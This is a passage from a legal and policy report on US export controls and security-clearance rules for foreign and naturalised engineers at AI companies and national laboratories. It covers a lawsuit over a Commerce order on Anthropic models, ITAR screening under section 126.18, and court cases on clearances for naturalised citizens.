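A customer, not Anthropic, challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web, Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would ask for enforcement to be blocked in the meantime.

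Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company also claimed that the model and its answers were informational materials, which would trigger the limit on the government's emergency economic powers.

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, while the case was pending. The government could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and that a company building on future Anthropic models needed to know whether he could.

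A win for Legion might not help Anthropic's employees much. Legion's developers were in Canada and used the model over the internet, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent them the model through that use. An engineer on a visa in San Francisco raises the deemed-export question instead. If her job involves opening the weights, Commerce has a much better argument that she receives the technology. A court could rule that remote use is not an export and still leave BIS free to require a licence for her.

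### The reported plan for an industry-wide bar

The Information reported in *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* that other developers feared Commerce would apply the same restriction to their staff. Just Security, citing The Information, writes that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but that industry pushback had kept the idea out of the June executive order.

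The evidence for this plan is thin, since it comes from one outlet's reporting and the published order contains nothing about it. It is also unclear how senior the officials were, whether they had drafted a text, and whether "foreign employees" would have included green-card holders. If green-card holders were included, the plan would have gone further than the letter to Anthropic and much further than the ordinary deemed-export rule.

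OpenAI had apparently taken the possibility seriously. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere (The State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026, citing The Information).

The government handled OpenAI's next release differently. At the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Reports describe a selection of partner organisations and do not mention a ban on OpenAI's own foreign engineers.

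## Arms export rules that ask about foreign contacts

The June letter sorted Anthropic's staff by immigration status and did not require the company to look into anyone's connections abroad. The ITAR, the State Department's export rules for military items, also start with status, but section 126.18 requires some employers to screen staff for regular travel to China, continuing contact with Chinese nationals and similar ties. This is the closest export law comes to a clearance inquiry. However, the section covers employers outside the United States, so an American AI developer cannot use it for its staff in California.

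### Every citizenship a person has held

The ITAR control "technical data", which is mainly information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify an item on the US Munitions List. Their deemed-export rule exempts the same people as the EAR's, but it treats a release as an export to more countries.

*22 CFR Part 120*, as it stood in September 2026, treats a release of technical data to a foreign person as an export to every country where she holds or has ever held citizenship, and to every country where she now holds permanent residency. Former permanent residency does not count. The EAR considers only her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

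An engineer might grow up in China as a Chinese citizen, later become a Canadian citizen, and then work in California on a visa. If her employer shows her a civil chip design, that counts as an export to Canada, but showing her a missile component counts as an export of data to both Canada and China, even if she gave up her Chinese citizenship twenty years ago.

The State Department chose this difference deliberately. When it revised its definitions in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), a commenter asked it to adopt the EAR test. It refused, saying the ITAR should have "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items". The State Department (2022) later proposed to count only current citizenship and residency. Its experience with the rule had persuaded it that a release should not automatically count as an export to a country where the recipient no longer holds either status.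 More than four years later, the regulation still counts former citizenship.

The regulatory definition does not mention country of birth, but licensing officers used to consider it. In answers archived in 2009, the State Department wrote that a foreign birthplace raised the question of whether the person had ties there that would indicate "a degree of loyalty and allegiance". This was normally a problem only if the country was on the ITAR's list of restricted countries, in section 126.1. For those countries, officers wanted evidence that the person had no significant ties there. Adjudicators consider similar ties when deciding security clearances.

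In September 2016, the department dropped country of birth from its vetting of foreign companies' employees, according to Learn Export Compliance's *DDTC Agreements Guidelines Updated* (2016). The change helps a Canadian born in Shanghai to Canadian parents, but it does little for the engineer in California because her former citizenship still counts.

### Which transfers section 126.18 covers

A foreign company with permission to receive American technical data may have employees who hold other citizenships that the permission does not cover. Without an exemption, the company would need the State Department's approval to share the data with them. Employers in allied countries objected that collecting citizenship information conflicted with their countries' human rights and privacy laws, and in 2011 the department responded by creating the exemption in section 126.18.

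The eCFR's current *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* covers foreign companies, foreign government bodies and international organisations that already have authority to receive the data. Paragraph (d), the simplest exemption, covers regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must stay within those countries or the United States while they receive the data, and must usually sign a non-disclosure agreement. A French engineer at a Canadian firm can therefore qualify without any inquiry into her contacts.

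Paragraphs (a) to (c) are for employers whose domestic laws, such as a ban on sorting staff by nationality, prevent them from applying paragraph (d). They allow a transfer only if the items are unclassified, the transfer falls within the existing licence, and it takes place entirely in the country where the employer operates. The employer must also have effective procedures to prevent diversion, which means data reaching a person or place, or being used for a purpose, that the licence does not cover. The employer can meet this condition by relying on a government clearance or by doing its own screening of the employee.

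The host country's government must grant the clearance. A clearance of any level is enough, according to the State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, published when the section was new. A Canadian employer can therefore rely on a low-level Canadian clearance and does not have to examine the employee's foreign ties again.

An employer that screens its own staff must look for "substantive contacts" with the countries in section 126.1. These include:

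- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payment from it
- any other conduct that indicates a risk of diversion.

The employer must also obtain a non-disclosure agreement, keep a written security plan, and hold its screening records for five years in case American investigators ask for them. The State Department explained that employers need to screen only people who need access to the controlled items and have no host-government clearance, which limits the work somewhat. It called "substantive contact" a discretionary standard and told companies to ask it about a particular contact only as a last resort.

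Section 126.18 states that nationality alone does not prohibit access. The State Department proposed deleting that sentence in 2022 but said that vetting was still meant to prevent diversion, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*. The sentence was still there in June 2026. But under the same section, an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise.

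### Substantive contacts beside Guideline B

The screening factors overlap with Guideline B, but they are fewer and come with much less guidance.

| Subject | Section 126.18 screening | Guideline B |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | No separate factor; contact with a relative can count as contact with a foreign national | A central concern, including a spouse's family |
| Travel | Regular travel to a listed country | Conduct abroad that leaves the person open to pressure |
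| Money and property | Business relationships, continuing payments or a residence | Substantial business, financial or property interests |
| Countries | Those listed in section 126.1 | Any country, with the risk assessed case by case |
| Evidence in the person's favour | No listed factors | Six mitigating conditions and the whole-person assessment |
| Who decides | The employer, or the State Department in difficult cases | A government agency |

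The most important omission from the ITAR factors is family. Most of the factors concern what the employee does, because they are meant to stop her from passing technology on. Guideline B also covers what a foreign government might do to someone she loves. For example, a man who has not spoken to his father in Shanghai for ten years may have no substantive contact under the ITAR, but a clearance adjudicator would still want to know whether a threat against his father could influence him.

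In other respects the ITAR wording is broader. It sets no minimum for how close or frequent a contact must be, and it covers nationals of a listed country wherever they live. Read literally, it could include an engineer's weekly chess game with a Chinese neighbour in Toronto. The word "substantive" presumably excludes such friendships, but employers have to draw the line themselves, and those worried about their licences have good reason to be cautious.

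Unlike Guideline B, the section gives no explicit credit for ties to the host country. A Canadian engineer can tell her employer about her house, her children and her career, but the regulation does not specify how these ties would rebut the presumption, and it does not give her a hearing.

### A Chinese-born engineer at a Canadian firm

Suppose a Toronto company makes navigation equipment for drones and has permission to receive American technical data. One of its engineers moved from Wuhan as a student and became a Canadian citizen, losing her Chinese citizenship. She calls her parents in Wuhan every week.

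Because she used to be a Chinese citizen, giving her the data also counts as sending it to China. Paragraph (d) might solve this, because she is now a national only of a NATO country. But the paragraph has no rule for former citizenship, and in 2011 the department still treated country of birth as relevant under an earlier version of the exemption. If Canadian law prevents a careful employer from relying on paragraph (d), the employer would probably prefer a clearance or screening.

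If the engineer already has a Canadian government clearance for another project, the company can rely on it; otherwise, it must screen her. Canada's Controlled Goods Program requires companies that handle certain defence items to register and to assess the security risk of employees who need access. Because the company carries out this assessment, the assessment fits the ITAR's screening route better than the clearance route. To satisfy section 126.18, the screening must cover her contacts with China.

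Her weekly calls are continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If the company considers them substantive, the presumption of diversion applies, and the company must keep her away from the data unless the State Department approves her. The department's *Guidelines for Implementing New Dual National/Third-Country National Policy for Agreements* (2011) allowed a company to request approval for a named employee. The company had to send her passport, CV, date and place of birth and job description, with a summary of her ties and an explanation of why it could not decide for itself. An approval also covered her work under future licences, but the company had to notify the department if it later found a clear risk.

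A colleague who was still a Chinese citizen and only a permanent resident of Canada would have been much less likely to be approved. When the State Department did the vetting itself in 2011, it generally refused people in his position, but would consider dual nationals whose main nationality was that of an unrestricted country.

### Clearances under the AUKUS exemption

The engineer would have had another option if she had settled in Australia or Britain. A separate exemption in section 126.7, named after the AUKUS defence partnership, lets approved users in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States exchange many military items without a licence. DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) reports that the final version took effect on publication on 30 December 2025. The exemption has territorial and financial limits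 and a list of excluded technologies. Australian and British companies enrol through their own governments, according to official commentary reproduced in *Bartlett's Annotated ITAR*.

Its companion provision for dual nationals, paragraph (e) of section 126.18, relies directly on clearances. An Australian or British citizen who also holds another nationality can receive classified defence items without a licence if she works for an approved user and holds an Australian, British or American clearance equivalent to Secret or higher. She must also be in one of those three countries, unless she is serving in their armed forces. The paragraph excludes no second nationality, so on its wording a person with British and Chinese citizenship could qualify, with a British clearance decision replacing an American licensing decision.

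Canada is not part of this arrangement. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* notice of August 2024 instead gave it faster licensing for certain exports. A Canadian clearance can therefore give an engineer in Toronto access to unclassified data under section 126.18, but the engineer needs another authorisation for classified data.

### When a model's answer is technical data

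An AI developer with no military customers can still be subject to the ITAR if, as Just Security argues, a model's answers can be technical data. For example, a detailed procedure for building a missile guidance component could meet the definition even if nobody at the company knows how to build one.

The definition leaves out general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and information in the public domain. But the ITAR exclusion for fundamental research is narrower than the EAR's and covers only research at accredited American institutions of higher learning. A company that tests its own model on weapons knowledge cannot use this exclusion, even if it intends to publish the results.

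Two positions that the State Department took in 2016 could also cause problems for developers. It declined to exempt object code, so a company that trained a model for a weapons system could not avoid the rules by arguing that weights resemble object code. If the model counted as software directly related to a defence item, giving the weights to an engineer on a visa would be an export. The department also said that anyone who gives a foreign person physical access to technical data is responsible for the export if that person views it. By analogy, a developer might be responsible for technical data that a foreign employee extracts from an unrestricted internal model. The analogy is imperfect because the department was writing about data that already existed.

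The Just Security article notes that the government has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. The article therefore suggests keeping some employees out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, such as certain chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations. They could still use the models for other work. This is a sensible way to reduce the risk, although a model could still unexpectedly give them a weapons-related answer during that other work.

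Section 126.18 would not help an American developer avoid these restrictions. It covers foreign employers, and under the 2011 guidelines American companies still needed a separate licence for each foreign employee. A researcher's access can therefore depend on which of her employer's offices she works in. Suppose a Chinese-born British citizen works for an AI company's London subsidiary, which has permission to receive certain technical data. She might gain access through a British clearance. If she transfers to San Francisco on a work visa, her American employer will need a licence to show her the same data, and her former Chinese citizenship will count against the application.

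## Naturalised citizens in court

Once the London researcher who transfers to San Francisco gets a green card, her former Chinese citizenship is no longer a problem under the ITAR. Becoming an American citizen later makes no further difference under the deemed-export rules, but it lets a company sponsor her for a clearance. An adjudicator will then judge any remaining ties she has to China.

### What the oath changes

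New US citizens swear an oath renouncing allegiance to every foreign state. The other country's law determines whether they also lose their old citizenship. Britain lets people keep it, whereas China ends the citizenship of people who settle abroad and acquire another. The deemed-export rules treat an American who is also British or Iranian like any other US citizen.

Naturalisation also strengthens a person's constitutional position. The federal government has wide freedom to treat non-citizens differently from citizens, but courts apply "strict scrutiny" to rules that divide citizens by national origin. The government must show that the distinction is necessary to a compelling interest and precisely tailored to it. In *Faruki v. Rogers* (1972), a court struck down a law requiring Foreign Service officers to have been citizens for at least ten years. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the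 law clearly discriminated in favour of people who were citizens from birth.

SEAD 4 sets no minimum period of citizenship for a clearance. The Defense Department set one in 1987, and two of its employees sued.

### The waiting period in *Huynh v. Carlucci*

Phong and Vien Huynh, a brother and sister, escaped communist rule in Vietnam in 1978 and became American citizens in 1985. Both worked at a Navy weapons research centre in Virginia, he as an electrical engineer and she as a computer scientist, according to Judge Thomas Hogan's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 11 February 1988. On Vien's first day, in July 1987, a supervisor told them that, because of a new rule, Phong might lose his job and Vien might never get a clearance. The centre later moved her to its public works department, where she could do computer work without a clearance.

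The rule covered naturalised citizens who came from any of 29 listed countries or areas, or who had lived in one for a significant part of their lives. They could not get a clearance until they had been citizens for five years or had lived in the United States for the past ten. The department admitted in court that it had also been secretly applying the rule to people from China, which was not on the list.

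The only exception was a limited access authorisation, much like the one for non-citizens today. It required a compelling need and a polygraph test, and it excluded anything the government would not release to the person's country of origin. The Huynhs, who were American citizens, would have had access only to information the United States was willing to release to Vietnam.

The department argued that it could not reliably obtain or check information about people's earlier lives in these countries. Hogan accepted that an adjudicator could consider this in an individual case, but he found too little evidence to justify a blanket rule. The department's counterintelligence chief, who said he knew of every espionage case since 1966, could identify only one spy in 22 years whom the rule would have kept from getting a clearance. In the previous three years, there had been at least 23 incidents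 of spying by citizens the rule did not cover.

This comparison is rough, because citizens the ban did not cover far outnumbered recent immigrants from 30 countries, and Hogan did not compare rates. But the government had reviewed such immigrants individually for decades, so the ban cannot explain why so few of them had become known spies.

The department also argued that the rule deserved a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because it only delayed people's eligibility. Hogan refused and added that he struggled to find even a rational basis for the rule, and that its only conceivable justification was convenience. He issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the department from enforcing the rule against the Huynhs while their case continued. He did not order the department to clear them, and it could still consider their vulnerability to coercion and Vietnam's hostility to the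 United States.

The waiting period affected hiring by contractors too. OCAHO, a Justice Department tribunal for immigration-related employment disputes, describes a job applicant at Raytheon who had become a citizen in late 1985. A company representative told him the job required a clearance and that he would need five to ten years of citizenship to be eligible for one. In 1994, the government's Special Counsel told him he had complained too late and that it saw no reason to believe the rule had led to citizenship-status discrimination.

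### Repeated checks in *Tiwari v. Mattis*

Three decades after the Huynhs' case, the Defense Department imposed extra checks on people it had recruited partly for their foreign backgrounds. Its Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI) programme began in 2009 and offered immigrants with medical training or scarce language skills a fast route to citizenship. New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) reported that more than 10,000 soldiers had served through the programme, which the department froze in 2016 because of security concerns.

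Recruits did not need a green card. Some were refugees or asylees, whom the deemed-export rule already exempted, but others held visas or temporary protected status. Most immigrants stop being foreign persons under the rule when they get a green card, but recruits with visas or temporary protected status did so only when they naturalised.

A Pentagon memorandum of September 2016 ordered continuous monitoring of everyone who had joined through MAVNI. Every two years, the department would run their names through intelligence and law-enforcement databases, even if they had become citizens and nobody suspected them of anything. They also needed to have been checked within the past two years to be eligible for a clearance.

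The monitoring continued after discharge for anyone who worked for the department or one of its contractors. According to the full court order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tiwari v. Shanahan* (2019), government witnesses agreed at trial that it would cover a Boeing truck driver with no access to classified information and a former soldier working on a defence project at Amazon. It would presumably also have covered a former MAVNI soldier working on a defence project at an AI company.

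The memorandum had also barred these soldiers from getting a clearance during their first enlistment. The department dropped that ban in June 2017, four months after the soldiers sued. Sergeant Valdeta Mehanja, a flight instructor with more than 2,000 flying hours, wanted to fly Black Hawk helicopters, but by the time she could get the necessary clearance, she had passed the age limit for applying to officer training.

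Seventeen naturalised soldiers challenged the two-yearly checks at a trial in Seattle. The government argued that the policy distinguished people by how they had enlisted, not by national origin, and that it did not apply to most naturalised citizens. In *Tiwari v. Mattis*, Judge Thomas Zilly rejected both arguments. Everyone the policy covered was by definition born outside the United States, and he relied on *Huynh* for the principle that a rule can discriminate by origin without covering every immigrant. The defence secretary had also been warned, in an internal memo from May 2017, of "significant legal constraints" on extra screening of naturalised soldiers without individual cause.

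The public evidence of danger was weak. A Pentagon official cited recruits with fraudulent visas for universities that did not exist, but his only example was a fake university that the Department of Homeland Security had created for a sting operation. He also cited a recruit who said he would help China in a crisis, but that man had declined American citizenship and identified himself as Josef Stalin. A third example, Chaoqun Ji, was a Chinese national who was facing prosecution but had never reached basic training. Government witnesses conceded that no naturalised MAVNI soldier had ever faced an espionage charge.

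The government's stronger evidence was classified. Witnesses said secret reviews had found hostile governments trying to place agents in the programme or recruit soldiers already in it. They also described warning signs such as unexplained wealth, undisclosed foreign travel and aggressive attempts to get clearances. Zilly chose not to read the reports, partly because the soldiers could not have answered them. He assumed the government's interest might be compelling and asked whether these particular checks were necessary.

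He concluded that they were not. The soldiers had already undergone more vetting to enlist than others do for the highest clearances, and the government offered no evidence that repeating one part of it every two years would reveal anything new. The policy also did not cover people with similar foreign ties, such as citizens by birth who had never lived in the United States before joining the military. His reasoning that the policy fitted its purpose poorly is persuasive, but it does not settle how serious the threat to the programme was.

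On 31 January 2019, Zilly permanently barred the department from requiring the checks without individual suspicion. Two weeks later, he narrowed the order to the 17 soldiers, saying that others in their position would benefit anyway. In April, the U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that it strongly disagreed but would not appeal, because Zilly had struck down only one part of the monitoring, MAVNI had stopped recruiting, and the Pentagon could still adopt revised policies. As a result, no appeals court ruled on his reasoning.

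Other MAVNI recruits had trouble becoming citizens in the first place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nio v. United States Department of Homeland Security* describes a class action by soldiers whose naturalisation the government had delayed or withheld under new vetting policies. In October 2017, the court stopped the Pentagon from withdrawing the certificates of honourable service that supported their applications.

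### A physicist's revoked clearance

Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a nuclear physicist born in Egypt, became a US citizen in 1988. Two years later, he joined Bettis Laboratory, a contractor-run facility that works on nuclear propulsion for Navy ships. Judge D. Brooks Smith's opinion in *El-Ganayni v. United States Department of Energy* (2010) sets out the facts as El-Ganayni alleged them, because the court had to assume they were true at that stage. El-Ganayni kept his security clearance through at least five re-evaluations. He was also a leader at a Pittsburgh mosque, and in 2006 and 2007 he gave speeches criticising the FBI and American policy in Iraq.

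In October 2007, the laboratory's security manager questioned El-Ganayni about suicide bombings, his contacts with other Muslims and money he sent to a family in Yemen. The manager also asked about a book on Islam that El-Ganayni had given to prisoners, which described ants that burst open to spray attackers with poison. At the end of the meeting, El-Ganayni learned that his clearance was suspended.

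The Department of Energy later accused El-Ganayni of "conflicting allegiances" and of sympathetic association with someone in a category ranging from spies and terrorists to representatives of hostile countries. Its letter copied the wording of the regulations and gave no details. El-Ganayni asked for a hearing, but the department's acting deputy secretary certified that a hearing would reveal classified information, and revoked his clearance. El-Ganayni lost his job three days later. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, which represented him, called the refusal to let him contest the decision unprecedented.

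El-Ganayni sued for a hearing rather than the return of his clearance. He claimed that the department had retaliated against him for his speeches, discriminated against him because of his religion and national origin, and broken its own rules. Smith held that courts can hear constitutional claims about how an agency revokes a clearance. But to win, El-Ganayni had to show why the department had revoked his, and *Egan* prevents courts from examining those reasons. A court also could not order the department to give an innocent explanation, or decide whether to believe one. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal of both constitutional claims.

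The procedural claim failed for a different reason. Courts can check whether an agency followed its own rules, but Executive Order 12968 lets the head of an agency deny an applicant the usual procedures, including a hearing, by certifying that they would harm national security. The order makes that certification conclusive.

### Why a written rule is easier to challenge

In *Huynh* and *Tiwari*, the government had a written policy stating which citizens it treated differently. The judges could compare that policy with its stated purpose without deciding whether a particular engineer or soldier was trustworthy. Smith had no such policy to review. El-Ganayni alleged a hidden motive for a decision about one person, and proving it would have required the court to examine that decision.

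Other individual claims have failed in the same way. Judge Paul Niemeyer recounts in the appeal that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reinvestigated its employee Mahmoud Hegab after he reported his marriage, then revoked his clearance. The trial judge had held that he could not review the revocation even if the motive was unconstitutional, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”*. The Fourth Circuit affirmed. In *Lee v. Garland*, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear Jason Lee's discrimination claim. FEDweek reports that Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, lost his clearance at the FBI after failing two polygraph tests.

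A challenge to a general policy can also fail. In *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (1990), the Ninth Circuit considered an equal-protection challenge to a Pentagon policy of investigating all gay applicants more thoroughly. In an opinion by Judge Melvin Brunetti, the court upheld the policy under a more lenient test than the one for national origin.

The precedents for naturalised citizens also have limited force. *Huynh* and *Tiwari* are trial-court decisions, which other judges do not have to follow. Hogan ruled less than two weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Egan*, and government lawyers could argue that courts should now defer more to the executive. Even so, an agency that published a ban on clearing Chinese-born citizens would run a serious risk of losing in court, but it would probably never have to explain its reasons to a judge if its adjudicators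 refused the same people one at a time.

### Whether Guideline B treats citizens equally

Guideline B does not mention naturalised citizens, but they are much more likely than other Americans to have parents or siblings abroad. This leads to the objection that a test based on foreign relatives is in practice largely a test of where someone comes from. The objection is stronger for applicants with family in hostile countries, because the Appeal Board places a "very heavy burden" on them.

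An equal-protection claim on this basis would still be difficult, because the challenger must normally prove that officials intended to discriminate, not just that a neutral rule affects one group more than another. Zilly could avoid this requirement because everyone under the MAVNI policy was foreign-born, whereas Guideline B also covers an Ohio-born engineer who marries into a Shanghai family.

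The government's best answer is that an engineer's relatives abroad are just as easy to threaten after she naturalises. Her earlier life there may also be hard to check, as the Pentagon argued in *Huynh*. Both reasons justify asking questions about her, but they are weaker grounds for refusing her when the only evidence against her is that her parents live abroad.

Individual review can be harsher than the rule that Hogan blocked. The mechanical engineer who lost his case in July 2026 had lived in the United States long enough to fall outside the 1987 ban. He received ordinary consideration and lost because of his parents, a concern that no waiting period will resolve.

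Better data would show how unequal the burden is. A 2026 amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives would require reports on clearance outcomes by ethnicity, national origin and race, where that information is available, starting with cases from January 2024. The reports would need to separate applicants with close relatives abroad from those without to show whether adjudicators were responding to family ties or to origin itself.

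### Proposals on dual and naturalised citizens

Some recent proposals would replace individual judgement with a fixed rule about citizenship. In *Pick a Side*, Pietrowicz (2025), a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues for barring dual citizens from classified information. The Center for Immigration Studies (2025), the think tank that published his report, says the ban should be a federal law with an exception for people who give up their foreign citizenship.

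A ban like this would be easy to understand, but it would match the risk poorly. The engineer with parents in Shanghai would probably be unaffected, because China ended her citizenship when she became American. A colleague with a British passport and no close family abroad would have to give it up.

A foreign-influence test could also affect people who do not know they are dual citizens. Canada widened citizenship by descent in December 2025, which may have made millions of people in the United States Canadian without their applying, according to Tully Rinckey's *Newly Expanded Canadian Citizenship Law Could Impact U.S. Security Clearance Holders* (2026). The law firm thinks this alone is unlikely to endanger a clearance under the current guidelines.

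The *Exclusive Citizenship Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno, would abolish dual citizenship. Dual citizens would have a year to renounce one of their citizenships, and the government would treat anyone who missed the deadline as having given up their American citizenship. An engineer at an AI company who missed the deadline would lose her eligibility for a clearance. The government would also treat her as an alien under immigration law, so the deemed-export rule would apply to her unless she obtained permanent residence or another exempt status.

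The bill would face a serious constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967) that Congress cannot take away citizenship that a person has not voluntarily given up. Taxes for Expats' *Exclusive Citizenship Act of 2025* (2026) reported that the bill had one cosponsor and no committee hearings. Legal experts told Reporting Texas (2026) that the plan was unworkable, and one saw no good way to police it.

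Similar ideas have come up outside clearance law. In May 2026, House Republicans renewed a push to bar dual citizens from serving in Congress (Rodriguez, 2026, *‘Literal Foreign Interference’ GOP Officials Push Congressional Dual Citizenship Ban*). The Atlantic's *Not American Enough* (2026) describes a wider effort by Republican lawmakers to restrict the rights of naturalised and dual citizens.

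In June 2025, a Justice Department memo made revoking citizenship a priority, including in cases against people who may endanger national security. Mantha-Hollands explains in *Denaturalization in the Trump Era* that the government can denaturalise someone only if they obtained citizenship unlawfully, for example by hiding an important fact. A naturalised engineer who lost her citizenship this way would also lose her eligibility for a clearance. She might become a foreign person again under export law, depending on her resulting immigration status.

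One bill would instead add protections for applicants. A statute already requires due process when executive-branch employees are denied a clearance or have one revoked. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Act* (2025) would extend that requirement to all individuals, including contractors' staff such as engineers at AI companies. But it would help someone in El-Ganayni's position only if courts read it as limiting the power to cancel a hearing by certification.

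## Foreign nationals at the US national laboratories

Naturalisation also changes which rules a researcher faces at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, where classified work takes place alongside open science and large AI projects. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. Other laboratories do mostly unclassified research and admit many foreign scientists. The department requires clearances for classified work and runs a separate review of non-citizens, which includes an export-control check.

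### Who needs a Q or L clearance

The Department of Energy's clearances are called Q and L. Much of what they protect is Restricted Data, a category the Atomic Energy Act created for information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. A Q clearance is roughly equivalent to Top Secret and covers the most sensitive weapons data, while an L clearance covers less sensitive classified information. Some people who handle weapons-usable material also need a clearance.

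An engineer would normally need a Q clearance to train a model on secret weapons-test data, but no clearance to train one on published climate records. Adjudicators use the same guidelines as for other clearances, so an applicant with parents in Shanghai raises the same concern about foreign influence.

Geraldine Richmond, under secretary for science and innovation in the Biden administration, described her own clearance at the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' February 2025 hearing, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*. She had worked in more than two dozen developing countries. Besides answering the usual questions about travel and finances, she had to say who had paid for her trips and take a polygraph test.

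### The review of foreign visitors and staff

A researcher who is not a citizen usually needs approval even for unclassified work. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, an order dated 31 March 2026, sets the current rules. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so the order binds them through their contracts. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, adopted it on 2 April, according to its *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

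The order covers employees as well as visitors, and it treats remote access like physical access. Its definition of a foreign national includes green-card holders, whom the deemed-export rule leaves out. A Chinese citizen with a green card therefore needs approval before she starts work at Berkeley Lab. The order exempts dual citizens with US citizenship, so it stops applying to her when she naturalises.

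The order treats a foreign national it covers as belonging to a "country of risk" if she was born there, is a citizen of it, or works for or represents an organisation based there. If she has ties to several countries, the strictest category applies. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai counts as Chinese under the order, although BIS would treat her as Canadian.

Suppose Berkeley Lab wants to hire her for an AI project. The laboratory must record what she will work on, which areas she will enter and why the department benefits. She fills in a supplementary questionnaire because of her birthplace. The department's counterintelligence office then requests an indices check, in which other government agencies search their records for information about her. The department recommends allowing 45 days for the check. A local counterintelligence officer also advises on the request.

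A manager, who must be a US citizen, makes the final decision. The head of the department's field office may make it or delegate it to the laboratory's director. If the manager disagrees with the counterintelligence officer, the dispute can go to an under secretary. The manager has to ensure that someone has evaluated and mitigated the risks. This is a more flexible standard than the one for clearances, where adjudicators must resolve any doubt against the applicant. Approval for a foreign national in her position lasts at most two years, and the order does not provide for a hearing if the manager refuses.

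The laboratory must also check whether showing her the technology requires an export licence. Its own approval does not replace one.

Some research needs further review even if it is not on any export-control list. The department keeps a Science and Technology Risk Matrix of emerging technologies that existing controls do not protect. If a project falls in a restricted area of the matrix, a national of a country of risk needs enhanced vetting and approval from an under secretary or their designee. Richmond listed AI and high-performance computing among the fields that the laboratories consider "extraordinarily high-risk". The matrix could therefore restrict work on a model even if its weights are not on the Commerce Control List.

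Outside the weapons laboratories, researchers who use the Department of Energy's shared scientific instruments and computers under a user agreement do not need the extra review under the matrix, though a Chinese national still needs an indices check first. Some of the department's most powerful supercomputers are user facilities, so this exception could cover a good deal of AI research.

Foreign staff also face limits on whom they may supervise or invite. A Chinese national generally cannot directly supervise a contractor employee who has a clearance, unless a senior official grants a waiver after a counterintelligence assessment. Even then, the supervisor may not see the classified part of that employee's work. A Chinese national may not host visitors from China or other sensitive countries. Paul Dabbar, who ran the department's science programmes in the first Trump administration, had complained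 at the hearing that a Chinese employee could recommend a Chinese group for a visit.

### The ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The defence act for fiscal year 2025 goes further at sites that support the nuclear weapons programme. Since 15 April 2025, it has generally required the department to keep citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of non-public areas there. The law covers Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, as well as weapons factories and sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Congress moved it to a different part of the US Code in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*, an April 2026 copy of the text, shows that the law still covered only those sites.

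The ban covers facilities that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of the department responsible for the weapons programme, so it does not automatically apply to a whole laboratory. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that the department may partition buildings used for both weapons work and basic science. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, is one such building.

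Permanent residents are exempt from the statutory ban, even if they are still Chinese citizens. The department's 2026 order describes access by "any citizen" of the four countries as absolutely prohibited and does not repeat this exemption. A laboratory that follows the order literally could turn away a Chinese citizen with US permanent residency whom the statute allows it to admit.

The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the person enters that the visit serves national security and that the visitor will not see classified information. The secretary must also certify that officials have consulted other agencies about the risks and that the background review found no previously unreported ties to a covered country's military or intelligence services. These conditions would suit a planned visit by a particular expert better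 than the routine hiring of an engineer.

The Biden administration had objected to an earlier House proposal to exclude Chinese and Russian citizens from the weapons laboratories. It warned that a ban would "severely limit" American contact with Chinese and Russian experts on stopping the spread of weapons, according to the American Institute of Physics. The final law partly meets this objection by exempting exchanges about terrorism and the spread of weapons that take place under treaties or other binding agreements.

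### How many Chinese nationals have access

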